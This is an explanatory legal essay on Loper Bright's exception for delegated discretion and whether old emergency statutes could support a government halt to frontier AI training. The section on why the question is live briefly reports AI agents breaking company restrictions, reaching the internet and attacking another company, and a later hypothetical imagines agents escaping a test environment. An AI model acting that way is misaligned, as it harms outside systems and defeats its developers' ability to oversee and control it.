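# Loper Bright's exception for delegated discretion, and whether it could support an emergency halt to AI training

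## Chevron, Loper Bright and the question of an AI halt

From 1984 to 2024, under a rule of United States administrative law called Chevron deference, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. But Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that some statutes, on their best reading, leave a choice to the agency, and he gave as examples statutes with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Government lawyers can now cite that passage, the discretion exception for short, when they want a court to respect an agency's choice.

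The exception bears on whether the government could impose an AI halt, a binding order to stop training some or all frontier models (the most capable AI systems) for a time. Training is the long computing run in which developers feed data to a model and adjust its billions of internal numbers. Congress has passed no statute on AI halts, so an official who wanted one in an emergency would have to rely on an older law with other purposes. Two candidates are the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President, after declaring an emergency, control transactions involving foreign interests.

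### Delegation and the work of the courts

Congress often passes a statute that sets an aim and some limits, then delegates the rest, giving an agency or the President the power to decide what Congress could have decided itself. Whoever receives that power can sometimes delegate it further. Under the fisheries statute behind Loper Bright, the Secretary of Commerce holds the power and has delegated it to the National Marine Fisheries Service. Eight regional councils draft a plan for each fishery, and the Service approves the plans and issues them as binding regulations. Parts of the power are narrow, such as limiting types of fishing gear, but another part is wide, since a plan may also include other measures "necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing the fishery. "Appropriate" is a flexible term, meaning that it sets a loose standard.

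A company that objects to an agency's action can usually sue, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs the court's review. Under section 706, the court decides "all relevant questions of law" but has less power over policy. It may strike down a policy choice that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". In practice, judges ask whether the agency gave adequate reasons and evidence for a choice it was entitled to make (arbitrary-and-capricious review). When an agency has found facts in a formal proceeding, the court asks only whether substantial evidence supports them.

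The fishing dispute involved a question of law (whether the Service may charge boat owners for the observers they must carry), a question of fact (what an observer costs per day), and a question of policy (what share of trips should carry observers).

The line between legal interpretation and agency discretion is less clear when an official applies a statutory word to particular facts. In the 1940s the Supreme Court accepted a labor board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees", and another agency's conclusion that a coal-burning railroad was not a coal "producer", because it thought Congress had left those determinations to the agencies. In Loper Bright, Chief Justice Roberts read both cases as limited to findings closely tied to the facts. He added that the Court was inconsistent even then, since in 1944 it rejected the wartime Price Administrator's conclusion about whether a warehouse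 was a public utility. Whether a given AI training run endangers national security would also be a mixed question of law and fact.

### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat all the polluting equipment in one plant as a single source, as though a bubble enclosed it. A company could then install a new boiler without going through the permit process for a new source, provided it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. If each boiler counted as a separate source, the company would have to go through that process even if it made those cuts.

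In Chevron, the Court set out a two-step test. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed the statute, whatever the agency thought. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible, and upheld a permissible reading even if the judge would have preferred another. The Court found that Congress had not said whether a "source" was a boiler or a plant, so it upheld the EPA's bubble, even though the EPA had changed its reading over the years.

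The Court eventually justified Chevron deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it expects the agency to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists two further assumptions, that agencies know their statutes better than courts do and that they answer to the voters, through the President, in a way that judges do not. Deference typically applied only where Congress had given the agency general authority to make rules with the force of law. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under Chevron in 2016, though lower courts relied on it until Loper Bright overruled it.

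### The herring boats

Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron deference, arose from the Atlantic herring fishery. Under the fisheries statute, a plan may require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress named three groups that must pay for observers, including foreign vessels and boats in the North Pacific, and capped the fees for two of the three at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It made no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service paid for their observers for a time. In 2020 it approved a rule under which observers would cover half of the trips by certain boats, and owners would have to hire an observer whenever the Service required one but did not supply one. The Service estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

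Two groups of family businesses and boat owners sued, and both lost under Chevron. In the first case, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous", moved to Chevron's second step and held that the agency's reading was reasonable. Judge Walker dissented, arguing that the statute's silence counted against the agency because Congress had listed who must pay and had not included herring boats. The second appeals court also ruled for the government but didn't say which of the two steps it relied on.

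The Supreme Court took up only the question of whether to keep Chevron. Six justices voted to overrule it, relying on the APA rather than the Constitution. Section 706 of the APA gives questions of law to the reviewing court and sets no deferential standard for them, although it does set such standards for policy and fact. Roberts rejected as a fiction the presumption that Congress delegates authority to agencies through ambiguity, reasoning that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting. Courts must find a statute's best reading, and a "permissible" reading that is not the best one is wrong. Judges may still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new, but that view does not bind them.

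The justices sent both cases back without deciding whether herring boats had to pay. They also left in place the earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including the one about the bubble.

Under Loper Bright, a judge can still conclude that the best reading of a particular statute is that Congress left the decision to the agency. The court then decides how far that power reaches and reviews the agency's reasoning within those limits under the more deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The legality of an AI halt would depend mostly on whether its contested features concern the limits of the agency's power or choices within them.

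In 2024 it was unclear how much Loper Bright would change. That December, the Congressional Research Service thought agencies might lose more cases in the lower courts, though fewer than expected if judges became more willing to find that a statute delegates authority. It suggested that Congress might respond with more specific statutes or more express delegations. These forecasts did not fit the AI rules of the time well, because there was no federal licensing law for AI that an agency could read broadly or narrowly. There was instead President Biden's 2023 executive order. As Bloomberg Law reported in *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), the order drew on the DPA to make developers of especially large models disclose their training activities and safety-test results. A lawsuit over that duty would have been about the reach of the DPA, a 1950 statute.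 President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

The major questions doctrine could decide an AI case before a court reached the discretion exception. Under that doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear congressional authorization, and a merely plausible reading of a broad provision is not enough. In 2022, for instance, the Court refused to read the Clean Air Act as giving the EPA power to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Under the discretion exception, a broad term is evidence that Congress meant to leave the choice to the agency, but once the stakes are high enough for the major questions doctrine to apply, breadth alone counts for little and may make a court suspicious.

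### Why the question is live

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for AI development to be slowed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the case in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea. Amodei's reasons included AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company, Hugging Face (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). President Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In the same post he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

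Trump was arguing against new rules, not announcing a halt, and he cited no statute in that line. But he was making a claim about existing law, and a later president, or Trump himself after a bad enough incident, could act on it.

The administration had used such power three months earlier. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. ABC News, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section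 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security and a provision of the export regulations.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), found the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export" at all. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access. No court had to rule on the question, because Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had made commitments on security and cooperation. Commerce kept the right to reimpose them. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), observes that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing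 of AI models in an executive order of June 2, ten days before the controls.

All of this concerned access to finished models. Stopping a company from training a new one is harder to describe as controlling an export.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to explicitly grant the power to halt AI training. The September 3 announcement of their bill from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an open-ended pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.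 The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human performance across a wide range of tasks.

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because only the President can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). A presidential declaration would make it possible to invoke IEEPA. The bill has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though Trump could veto it.

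If the bill passed, the initial pause would rest on a decision by Congress, and a court would have little need for the discretion exception. The exception would matter again once the new agency had to decide which training was safe enough to resume. Until the bill passes, any AI halt has to be based on existing statutes.

### A 90-day order

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test environment and do serious damage to outside systems. The President invokes an emergency statute and delegates authority under it to the Commerce Department. Commerce then orders every company in the country to halt for 90 days any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing.

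A company suing to block the halt would first argue that Congress never gave anyone power to stop private firms from training models, even in an emergency. It may also dispute the facts, saying that the incident came from careless testing and had nothing to do with the scale of training. And it may attack the order as bad policy, because the 90-day period is arbitrary and the computing threshold covers harmless projects while missing dangerous small ones. The government would want the court to treat as much of the dispute as possible as a matter of fact or policy, which courts review more deferentially than questions of law. If the statute allows whatever measures are "necessary", the government would argue that Congress delegated the choice of measure to the executive, and that this choice includes a training ban. The company would answer that the judge must decide whether "necessary" measures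 can include a training ban at all, because that question concerns the limits of the delegated power.

In the first of two smaller hypothetical orders, Commerce pauses the training of a single model at one company. The June controls are the nearest real precedent, though they restricted access rather than training. A pause this narrow would cost the economy far less, which weakens the major questions objection, but it is more open to the charge that the government has singled out a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein reports that some saw the June order as part of a vindictive campaign against Anthropic.

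In the other case, Commerce requires companies to report any training run above the threshold but does not stop any. Biden's 2023 executive order imposed a similar requirement. Reporting takes some staff time and makes a company reveal some information it would otherwise keep secret, while a 90-day stop could leave very expensive chips idle. A judge who accepts that a statute allows a reporting requirement could still be unwilling to accept that it allows a stop.

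## What the opinion says about delegated discretion

The discretion exception takes up two paragraphs and two footnotes in a majority opinion of more than 30 pages. It comes at the end of the Supreme Court's discussion of the APA, just before the Court explains why Chevron deference conflicted with that statute. Roberts first argues that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. He then writes that a statute, correctly read, may leave an agency "a degree of discretion", and that Congress has often passed such statutes. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Petrovic, Tobia, and Walters on Statutory Delegations of Discretion* (2026), whether Loper Bright proves to be a revolution or a marginal change will depend heavily on that remark.

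Whether a particular statute delegates discretion is a question of law, so the judge answers it without deferring to the agency. Roberts cited Louis Jaffe, a professor who had served in several New Deal agencies, for this point, and added that courts before Chevron had looked for such delegations one statute at a time. In an AI case, the Commerce Department could not settle the question by asserting that Congress had given it discretion.

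The justices did not apply the exception to the herring boats, even though the fisheries statute allows measures that are "necessary and appropriate". A judge who disliked the exception could therefore call it a dictum, a remark unnecessary to deciding the case. Justice Gorsuch, in a concurring opinion about precedent, recalled that common-law judges gave dicta less weight. But the exception is hard to dismiss as an aside, because Roberts returned to it in the last lines of the opinion, writing that when a statute validly delegates authority, courts "must respect the delegation".

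### The three kinds of statute

Some statutes tell an agency to define a word. Roberts cites the Supreme Court's *Batterton v. Francis* (1977) for these statutes. The case concerned welfare payments to families with an unemployed father. Congress at first let each state define unemployment for this program, but in 1968 it gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare the power to set the standards. The Secretary generally counted a father as unemployed if he worked less than 100 hours a month, but let states exclude men who were on strike, had quit or had lost their jobs for misconduct. Maryland excluded them, and families who lost benefits sued. The lower courts ruled for the families, reasoning in part that a man fired for misconduct is still out of work.

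The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that Congress had given the Secretary, rather than the courts, the main responsibility for interpreting "unemployment". Judges could set the regulation aside only if the Secretary had exceeded his authority or acted arbitrarily, not merely because they would have read the word differently. The Court contrasted this with a 1946 case about the word "wages" in another part of the Social Security Act. Congress had not asked the Social Security Board to define "wages", and the Board lost when it tried to exclude back pay.

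Under Batterton, the agency's freedom came from an explicit instruction, and both statutes Roberts cited in footnote 5 contain one. The first exempts from federal wage law some domestic workers who provide companionship to people too old or infirm to care for themselves, and lets the Secretary define the terms. The second requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission defines it. An AI halt would fit this model only if an emergency statute told an official to define the word in dispute.

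Other statutes let an agency make rules to "fill up the details". The phrase comes from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), which concerned court procedure rather than agencies. According to Ballotpedia's *Wayman v. Southard*, Kentucky's legislature wanted federal courts in the state to follow its procedures for writs of execution, the orders that courts issue to enforce their judgments. Marshall held that state legislatures could not control federal courts in this way. He also considered whether Congress had given away legislative power by letting those courts make their own procedural rules.

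Marshall answered that Congress must regulate "important subjects" entirely by itself, but that on matters "of less interest" it may pass a general provision and let others fill in the details (reprinted in University of Chicago Press, *Article 1, Section 1*). He admitted that nobody had drawn the exact line between the two. The Court found no impermissible delegation (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2016).

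Roberts quoted only the half of Marshall's distinction that lets Congress delegate details. A company fighting an AI halt would quote the other half, which reserves important subjects for Congress, since a nationwide stop to training looks more like an important subject than a detail. The government would answer that Congress had already made the important decision, to protect the country in an emergency, and had left only the means to the executive. Roberts gave Wayman half a sentence, which is too little to settle that argument. The environmental lawyer Patrick Jacobi, in *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, calls this category the least defined of the three.

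Finally, some statutes let an agency regulate within the limits of a term that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Roberts took that phrase from the Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about power plants. Government lawyers would probably rely on this category to defend an AI halt, because it applies even if Congress has not expressly directed the agency to define a term.

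### The wording of footnote 6

Roberts wrote "such as" before "appropriate" and "reasonable", so he did not mean the list to be complete. But "necessary" is not on it. That word appears only in footnote 6, where it is paired with "appropriate" in one of two examples of flexible statutes. The example is the Clean Air Act, which tells the EPA to regulate power plants if its Administrator finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary".

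A lawyer defending an order under a statute that said only "necessary" would have to argue that the word works the same way as "appropriate". Michigan v. EPA, which interpreted this same provision, gives some reason to doubt that. The EPA had argued that Congress treated power plants separately because it was unsure whether they would still need regulating once other rules had taken effect. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that if this had been the only reason, Congress would have told the agency to decide only whether regulation was "necessary". On that view, whether regulation is "necessary" depends on whether a problem remains after other measures have taken effect, while whether it is "appropriate" depends on every relevant consideration. A company could therefore challenge an AI halt as unnecessary by arguing that a pause at one laboratory would have been enough.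 The government would reply that somebody has to judge what an emergency requires, and that Congress chose the executive.

The other example in footnote 6 is a water pollution provision that calls for limits on discharges whenever, "in the judgment of" the EPA Administrator, the discharges would interfere with the water quality needed to protect public health, water supplies and other things. As Roberts quoted it, this provision contains neither "appropriate" nor "reasonable". Like the power-plant provision, it has a judgment clause, meaning words identifying whose assessment counts. In the power-plant provision, the clause is "if the Administrator finds".

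Roberts did not comment on these clauses. They may be in the footnote only because regulatory statutes often contain them, in which case a flexible term is enough without one. The main text favors this reading, because it refers to limits imposed by "a term or phrase" and gives two bare adjectives as examples. But the footnote cites a statute that contains neither adjective, which would be an odd way to illustrate their power. This suggests that the judgment clause may be what delegates discretion. A statute that allowed "appropriate" measures "as the President deems" would satisfy either reading, but if it said only "appropriate," the government would have to rely on the main text.

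### The constitutional check

Even when a statute delegates discretion to an agency, the Supreme Court requires the judge to check that the delegation is constitutional, determine its boundaries, and ensure that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. In a lawsuit over the 90-day halt, the judge would therefore also have to decide whether Congress could constitutionally delegate the power to order such a halt.

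The justices took up the constitutional question a year after Loper Bright, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else but may leave discretion to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telecommunications for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay for it. The statute sets no rate or cap, but requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient" for the programs. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2 percent of a company's projected revenue. The nonprofit Consumers' Research, a telecommunications company and several consumers argued that Congress had given away the power to tax without limiting it.

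The challengers lost by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. Justice Elena Kagan, who had dissented in Loper Bright, wrote for the majority. The Supreme Court (2025) asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy that the FCC must pursue and the boundaries it must not cross. Kagan found that the word "sufficient" in the statute set a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 boxes of pizza. The statute also limited what the money could buy by directing the FCC to consider factors such as whether a service was essential to education, health or safety and whether most residential customers already subscribed to it.

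Much of the Supreme Court's nondelegation precedent would help the government defend an AI halt. The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935, and it has upheld statutes with standards as loose as "public interest" and "just and reasonable". But it read those phrases together with the surrounding statutory provisions, so a flexible term with little context would be easier to attack. The Court has also said that Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. A nationwide halt would be closer to the first.

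One of the two statutes from 1935 is also uncomfortably similar to a power to stop AI training. It let the President ban the transport of petroleum products but gave him no criterion for deciding whether or when to do so. The DPA and IEEPA at least tie the President's powers to national defense or a declared emergency. Under Consumers' Research, a court is therefore unlikely to strike down either statute as a whole, though a company could still cite the constitutional problem to argue for a narrow reading.

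Some justices may demand more of a delegation than the majority did. Justice Thomas joined all of Roberts' opinion in Loper Bright, including the discretion exception. But in an earlier case, Michigan v. EPA, he objected to the idea that the word "appropriate" was broad enough to let the EPA choose for itself between public health, a pristine environment and economic security, a power he could only describe as legislative.

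### How the EPA lost under "appropriate"

The power-plant case shows how much a court can still require of an agency whose statute uses a flexible term. Under the Clean Air Act's program for hazardous pollutants such as mercury, the EPA must regulate most kinds of industrial plant once their emissions pass a set tonnage. It may regulate power plants only if, after studying the hazards to health, it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary." The EPA found regulation appropriate because the emissions were dangerous and the technology to reduce them existed, and necessary because other rules had not removed the danger. It decided that cost was irrelevant at that stage.

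The EPA estimated that the regulation would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. It valued the quantifiable benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants at $4 million to $6 million a year. Side benefits, including lower emissions of fine particles and sulfur dioxide, raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion, but the EPA had not relied on them when it decided to regulate.

Scalia, writing for five justices, accepted that "appropriate" gives an agency flexibility, but said the agency must still consider every important aspect of the problem, which he thought plainly included cost. The EPA argued that it could consider cost later, when deciding how strictly to regulate. Scalia compared this to deciding that a Ferrari is an "appropriate" purchase without considering the price, because one will consider it when choosing the sound system. He let the EPA decide how to take cost into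 account and did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. He also declined to uphold the rule based on its side benefits, because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

Kagan and three other justices dissented. They thought the EPA had considered cost repeatedly at later stages, for example by requiring plants to match the emissions that the best performers in their group had already achieved. But Kagan agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if the EPA had given cost no thought at all. The justices disagreed about when and how the agency had to consider cost, and none thought "appropriate" allowed it to ignore cost altogether.

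If Commerce relied on the word "appropriate" to halt AI training, it would have to consider more than the expense of idle chips. The Supreme Court counted any disadvantage as a cost, including harm that a regulation might do to health. A halt could delay medical research or work on making the models safer. If officials drafted the order in a hurry and addressed only the danger of further training, government lawyers could not supply the missing analysis later in court.

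It is less clear which of its duties the Court was performing when it ruled against the EPA. Scalia began with the requirement of reasoned decisionmaking, but he applied Chevron and held that the EPA had *interpreted* the provision unreasonably. After Loper Bright, a judge could rule against the EPA on either of two grounds. The judge could say that the best reading of the statute requires attention to cost and that the agency exceeded the boundaries of its authority, or that the EPA had the power to regulate but used it without adequate reasons.

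This difference could decide an AI case. Suppose a company argues that a halt cannot be "appropriate" for firms that had no part in the incident. If their innocence limits Commerce's power, the judge decides the question independently. If it is one of several factors, Commerce can weigh it, conclude that the danger outweighs it, and win.

### One best meaning and the agency's choice

A few pages after the exception, Roberts wrote that every statute has "a single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts it. An agency can still have discretion under this rule, because the best meaning of a statute may be that the agency chooses from a range of options. If a city council tells its parks director to close the gates at a "reasonable" hour in winter, the instruction has one meaning, and the director could comply by closing them at five or at six. If the council bans "vehicles" from the park without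 saying whether bicycles count, a judge has to decide whether they do. The dispute in Chevron over whether a "stationary source" was a boiler or a whole plant was of this second kind. Roberts quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that an ambiguity "is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power".

The distinction also affects how freely an agency can change its position. A new administration cannot change a word's single fixed meaning, but where Congress delegated a choice, the agency may choose differently as circumstances change if it gives adequate reasons. Roberts complained that Chevron let agencies change course even when Congress had given them no power to do so, which implies that Congress can give them that power. Commerce could therefore end a halt based on the discretion exception early if the danger passed, and impose it again after another incident.

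In a lawsuit over an AI halt, the government would argue that "appropriate" gives the agency a range of options that includes a training ban, while the company would argue that the word is ambiguous on that point. The company could add that, according to the Supreme Court, deference to an agency is perhaps least justified when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own authority.

The opinion's text probably favors the company when the dispute is over whether the agency may use a whole kind of measure, such as a training ban. A court's duty to fix the boundaries of the agency's power would mean very little if a flexible term let the agency fix them itself. If a court accepted that the power covered training bans, the government would be in a much stronger position to defend its choices on the length of the halt, the computing threshold and the exemptions.

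### Kagan's dissent and a hypothetical AI law

Kagan's dissent in Loper Bright argued that a judge sometimes uses every tool of interpretation and still finds that Congress's instructions have "run out". Like the Court in its earlier cases, she presumed that Congress would want the agency to fill the gap. She pointed out that courts decide questions of law under section 706, but that the section does not expressly require them to decide afresh. She also relied on five decisions from the 1940s, including the newsboys and coal-burning railroad cases, and on a study that found judges agreed more when they applied Chevron.

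Roberts replied that Kagan's test gave judges no guidance, because one judge might see ambiguity everywhere and another might never find any. He also discounted the study, reasoning that judges would naturally agree more often under a rule that usually required them to accept the agency's answer. Kagan ended by quoting Chevron's statement that judges are not experts in the field. Roberts answered that they are experts when the field is legal interpretation. But he accepted that an agency's view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

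Part of Roberts' criticism also applies to his own exception, because he gave no test for deciding when a word is flexible enough to delegate a choice. Two judges could disagree about "necessary" as easily as they used to disagree about ambiguity. The main difference is that Kagan would presume that the agency may fill a gap, while Roberts requires the judge to find a delegation in the statute.

Kagan had raised AI at the oral argument in January 2024. WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US* recounts that she imagined Congress passing a sweeping AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies. Many of those delegations would survive under Roberts's later opinion. An agency told to define "frontier model" would be in the same position as the Secretary in Batterton, and an agency with power to require "appropriate" safeguards would have the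 kind of flexibility that the EPA had. But if the law required "developers" to test their models and left it unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model counts as one, a court would have to decide.

Congress could reduce the number of such cases by delegating more questions expressly. But it wrote the DPA in 1950 and IEEPA in 1977. Unless Congress amends them, a judge reviewing an AI halt under either statute would have to decide whether its words delegate a choice about a technology that did not exist when they were written.

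## The broad reading: a flexible term gives the agency the choice

On the broad reading of the discretion exception, a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" is normally enough to delegate a policy choice, even if the statute does not name the official whose judgment counts. It would also matter little that Congress wrote the DPA and IEEPA before anyone had trained a frontier model. Jacobi cites a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court treated broad language as a deliberate way to leave room for new circumstances and scientific developments. He also cites a 1998 decision in which the Court held that a statute is broad rather than ambiguous when it covers a situation Congress did not foresee.

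Both decisions would help a lawyer who wanted to apply an old statute to AI. But in each case the justices interpreted the statute themselves, and in 2007 they ruled against the EPA, which had denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The lawyer would need a further argument to show that the agency, rather than the judge, decides what a broad word requires.

That argument begins with words such as "reasonable", which allow more than one answer. Several prices for electricity could be reasonable, so no dictionary or measurement can identify a single correct one. Goodson (2024), in *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference*, argues that such words are not ambiguous, because they plainly leave a range open. When Congress puts an agency in charge of such a statute, it knows that the agency must choose something within that range in order to act. Roberts himself gave "appropriate"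 and "reasonable" as examples of flexible terms.

Several scholars cited in *The Gray Area* (Stephenson 2026) point out that if a vague statute does not delegate to an agency, it delegates in practice to the courts. A judge who refused to let Commerce decide what was "appropriate" would have to make that policy decision himself or herself.

Congress often uses flexible terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". Nine environmental and natural resources laws, including the Clean Air Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Mining Act of 1872, contain more than 1,500 provisions that delegate authority to federal agencies. In passages about agency decisions, "appropriate" occurs about 130 times and "reasonable" about 100 times. The laws expressly instruct an agency to define a term nearly 40 times, while more than 210 provisions tell an agency to set or approve a standard. These counts suggest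 that Congress doesn't use flexible terms by accident. They don't prove that every "appropriate" delegates a choice, and some of the provisions also have a judgment clause, such as one that lets the EPA require whatever testing it "deems reasonable". Congress may also draft emergency statutes differently.

### A power to choose

Goodson, the deputy director of a policy institute at New York University's law school, thinks that lawyers often confuse discretion with Chevron deference. An official who decides whether a "stationary source" is a boiler or a whole plant, as in Chevron, is interpreting the statute. But an official who picks a wholesale electricity rate under the federal "just and reasonable" standard is using a power that Congress conferred.

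Under Chevron, a court accepted an agency's interpretation of a statute out of respect for the agency's judgment. When a statute gives an agency discretion, a court must accept the agency's choice because Congress assigned that choice to the agency. Loper Bright ended Chevron deference but, on Goodson's account, did not change how courts treat delegated discretion.

Goodson illustrates the confusion with a 2013 case about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The appeals court in Washington called "just and reasonable" ambiguous and invoked Chevron, but then asked only whether the Commission had exceeded the bounds of its considerable discretion. Goodson thinks the court reached the right result but mislabeled its reasoning as Chevron deference. If so, some decisions that cite Chevron never depended on it, and courts would decide them the same way today.

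Justice Brett Kavanaugh supports the distinction. In 2016, as an appeals judge, he criticized Chevron but wrote that courts should still defer when a statute uses terms like "reasonable", "appropriate", "feasible" or "practicable". He repeated the list in a 2019 opinion about agencies' readings of their own regulations. Goodson suspects that Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in Loper Bright, helped to get the exception into the opinion. Kavanaugh's public remarks since the decision fit that guess. Stephenson quotes him warning against "over-read[ing]" Loper Bright, because Congress often gives agencies broad authority.

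Neither Kavanaugh's list nor the main text of the exception includes "necessary". The list is open-ended, so the omission proves little, but "necessary" is not clearly one of the flexible terms that, on Goodson's reading, give the agency the choice. It can mean indispensable or merely useful, and choosing between those meanings looks like interpretation. Someone has to make that choice before there is a range of measures to pick from. Goodson accepts that some terms lie in a gray area between "reasonable" and "stationary source", and says that context may show where they belong.

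### Drawing lines and choosing between meanings

Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, offers courts a way to sort these borderline terms. He draws it from the two 1940s decisions about the newsboys and the coal-burning railroad, and calls it the Gray doctrine after the railroad case, *Gray v. Powell* (1941). Under this doctrine, if a statute gives an agency a task, such as issuing permits or imposing penalties, that requires it to decide which cases fit an imprecise category, a court should presume that Congress left that decision to the agency. If the dispute is about which of two or three distinct meanings a word has, the judge should decide without deferring to the agency.

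The newsboys case involved both kinds of question. The Supreme Court first decided for itself that "employee" in the labor statute did not carry its common-law meaning. It then accepted the labor board's conclusion that newsboys were employees. Under Chevron, the Court could have deferred to the board on both points. Stephenson lists other disputes that would move from agencies to judges, including which noun a modifier modifies and which of two conflicting sections prevails. Judges would also decide whether an agency must consider a particular factor, though the agency would decide how much weight to give it. Similarly, in the power-plant case, the EPA had to consider cost but could choose how.

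Stephenson's proposal is broader than Goodson's in one respect, because it covers imprecise words such as "producer", "small" and "area", which are much less open-ended than "appropriate". Roberts read the 1940s decisions narrowly and called the Court inconsistent, which gives the proposal little support.

Stephenson answers that Roberts misused his sources. Roberts quoted the legal scholar Bernard Schwartz on the "embarrassingly large number" of decisions that departed from Gray. But Schwartz added that the vast majority of them were not really inconsistent with it. Schwartz found that one reason the Court withheld deference was that the agency had not held a full formal hearing, and Stephenson says this explains the warehouse case, the only example Roberts gave. He also says that nearly every expert who wrote about the APA in the years after 1946 thought section 706 restated existing law,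 which would have included Gray.

The history is persuasive up to a point, but Stephenson is making a proposal to the lower courts, and he concedes that a judge could read the exception as covering only words as vague as Roberts' two examples. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation opposes deference, but its *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* (2026) says that his article "deserves serious engagement".

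The proposal also has limits that would matter a great deal in a case about an AI halt. Notice & Comment's *Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright*, a short version that Stephenson wrote for an administrative law blog, turns it into four steps:

1. The court asks whether the statute expressly lets the agency define the disputed term.
2. If it does not, the court resolves every question that comes down to a choice between distinct meanings.
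3. If an imprecise term still remains, the court presumes that the agency may draw the line.
4. The court upholds the agency's line if it is reasonable.

At the third step, the court should normally drop the presumption if the agency announced its view in a non-binding statement without a relatively formal procedure, such as public comment or a hearing. The court should also drop the presumption if the line is so extraordinarily significant that Congress must have had a specific intention about it. A 90-day halt would be binding, but Commerce might issue it within days and without public comment. A company would also argue that Congress must have had a view on a nationwide stop. Stephenson's argument would help the government much more in defending a reporting rule that Commerce had adopted after public comment.

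### A small number of whales

The Marine Mammal Protection Act generally bars projects that would harass protected animals, but it lets the Interior Department permit some that would harass only "small numbers" of them. In Stephenson's example of right whales, less than 1 percent of the population is clearly a small number, and more than half clearly is not. The statute does not specify whether 5, 15 or 30 percent would count.

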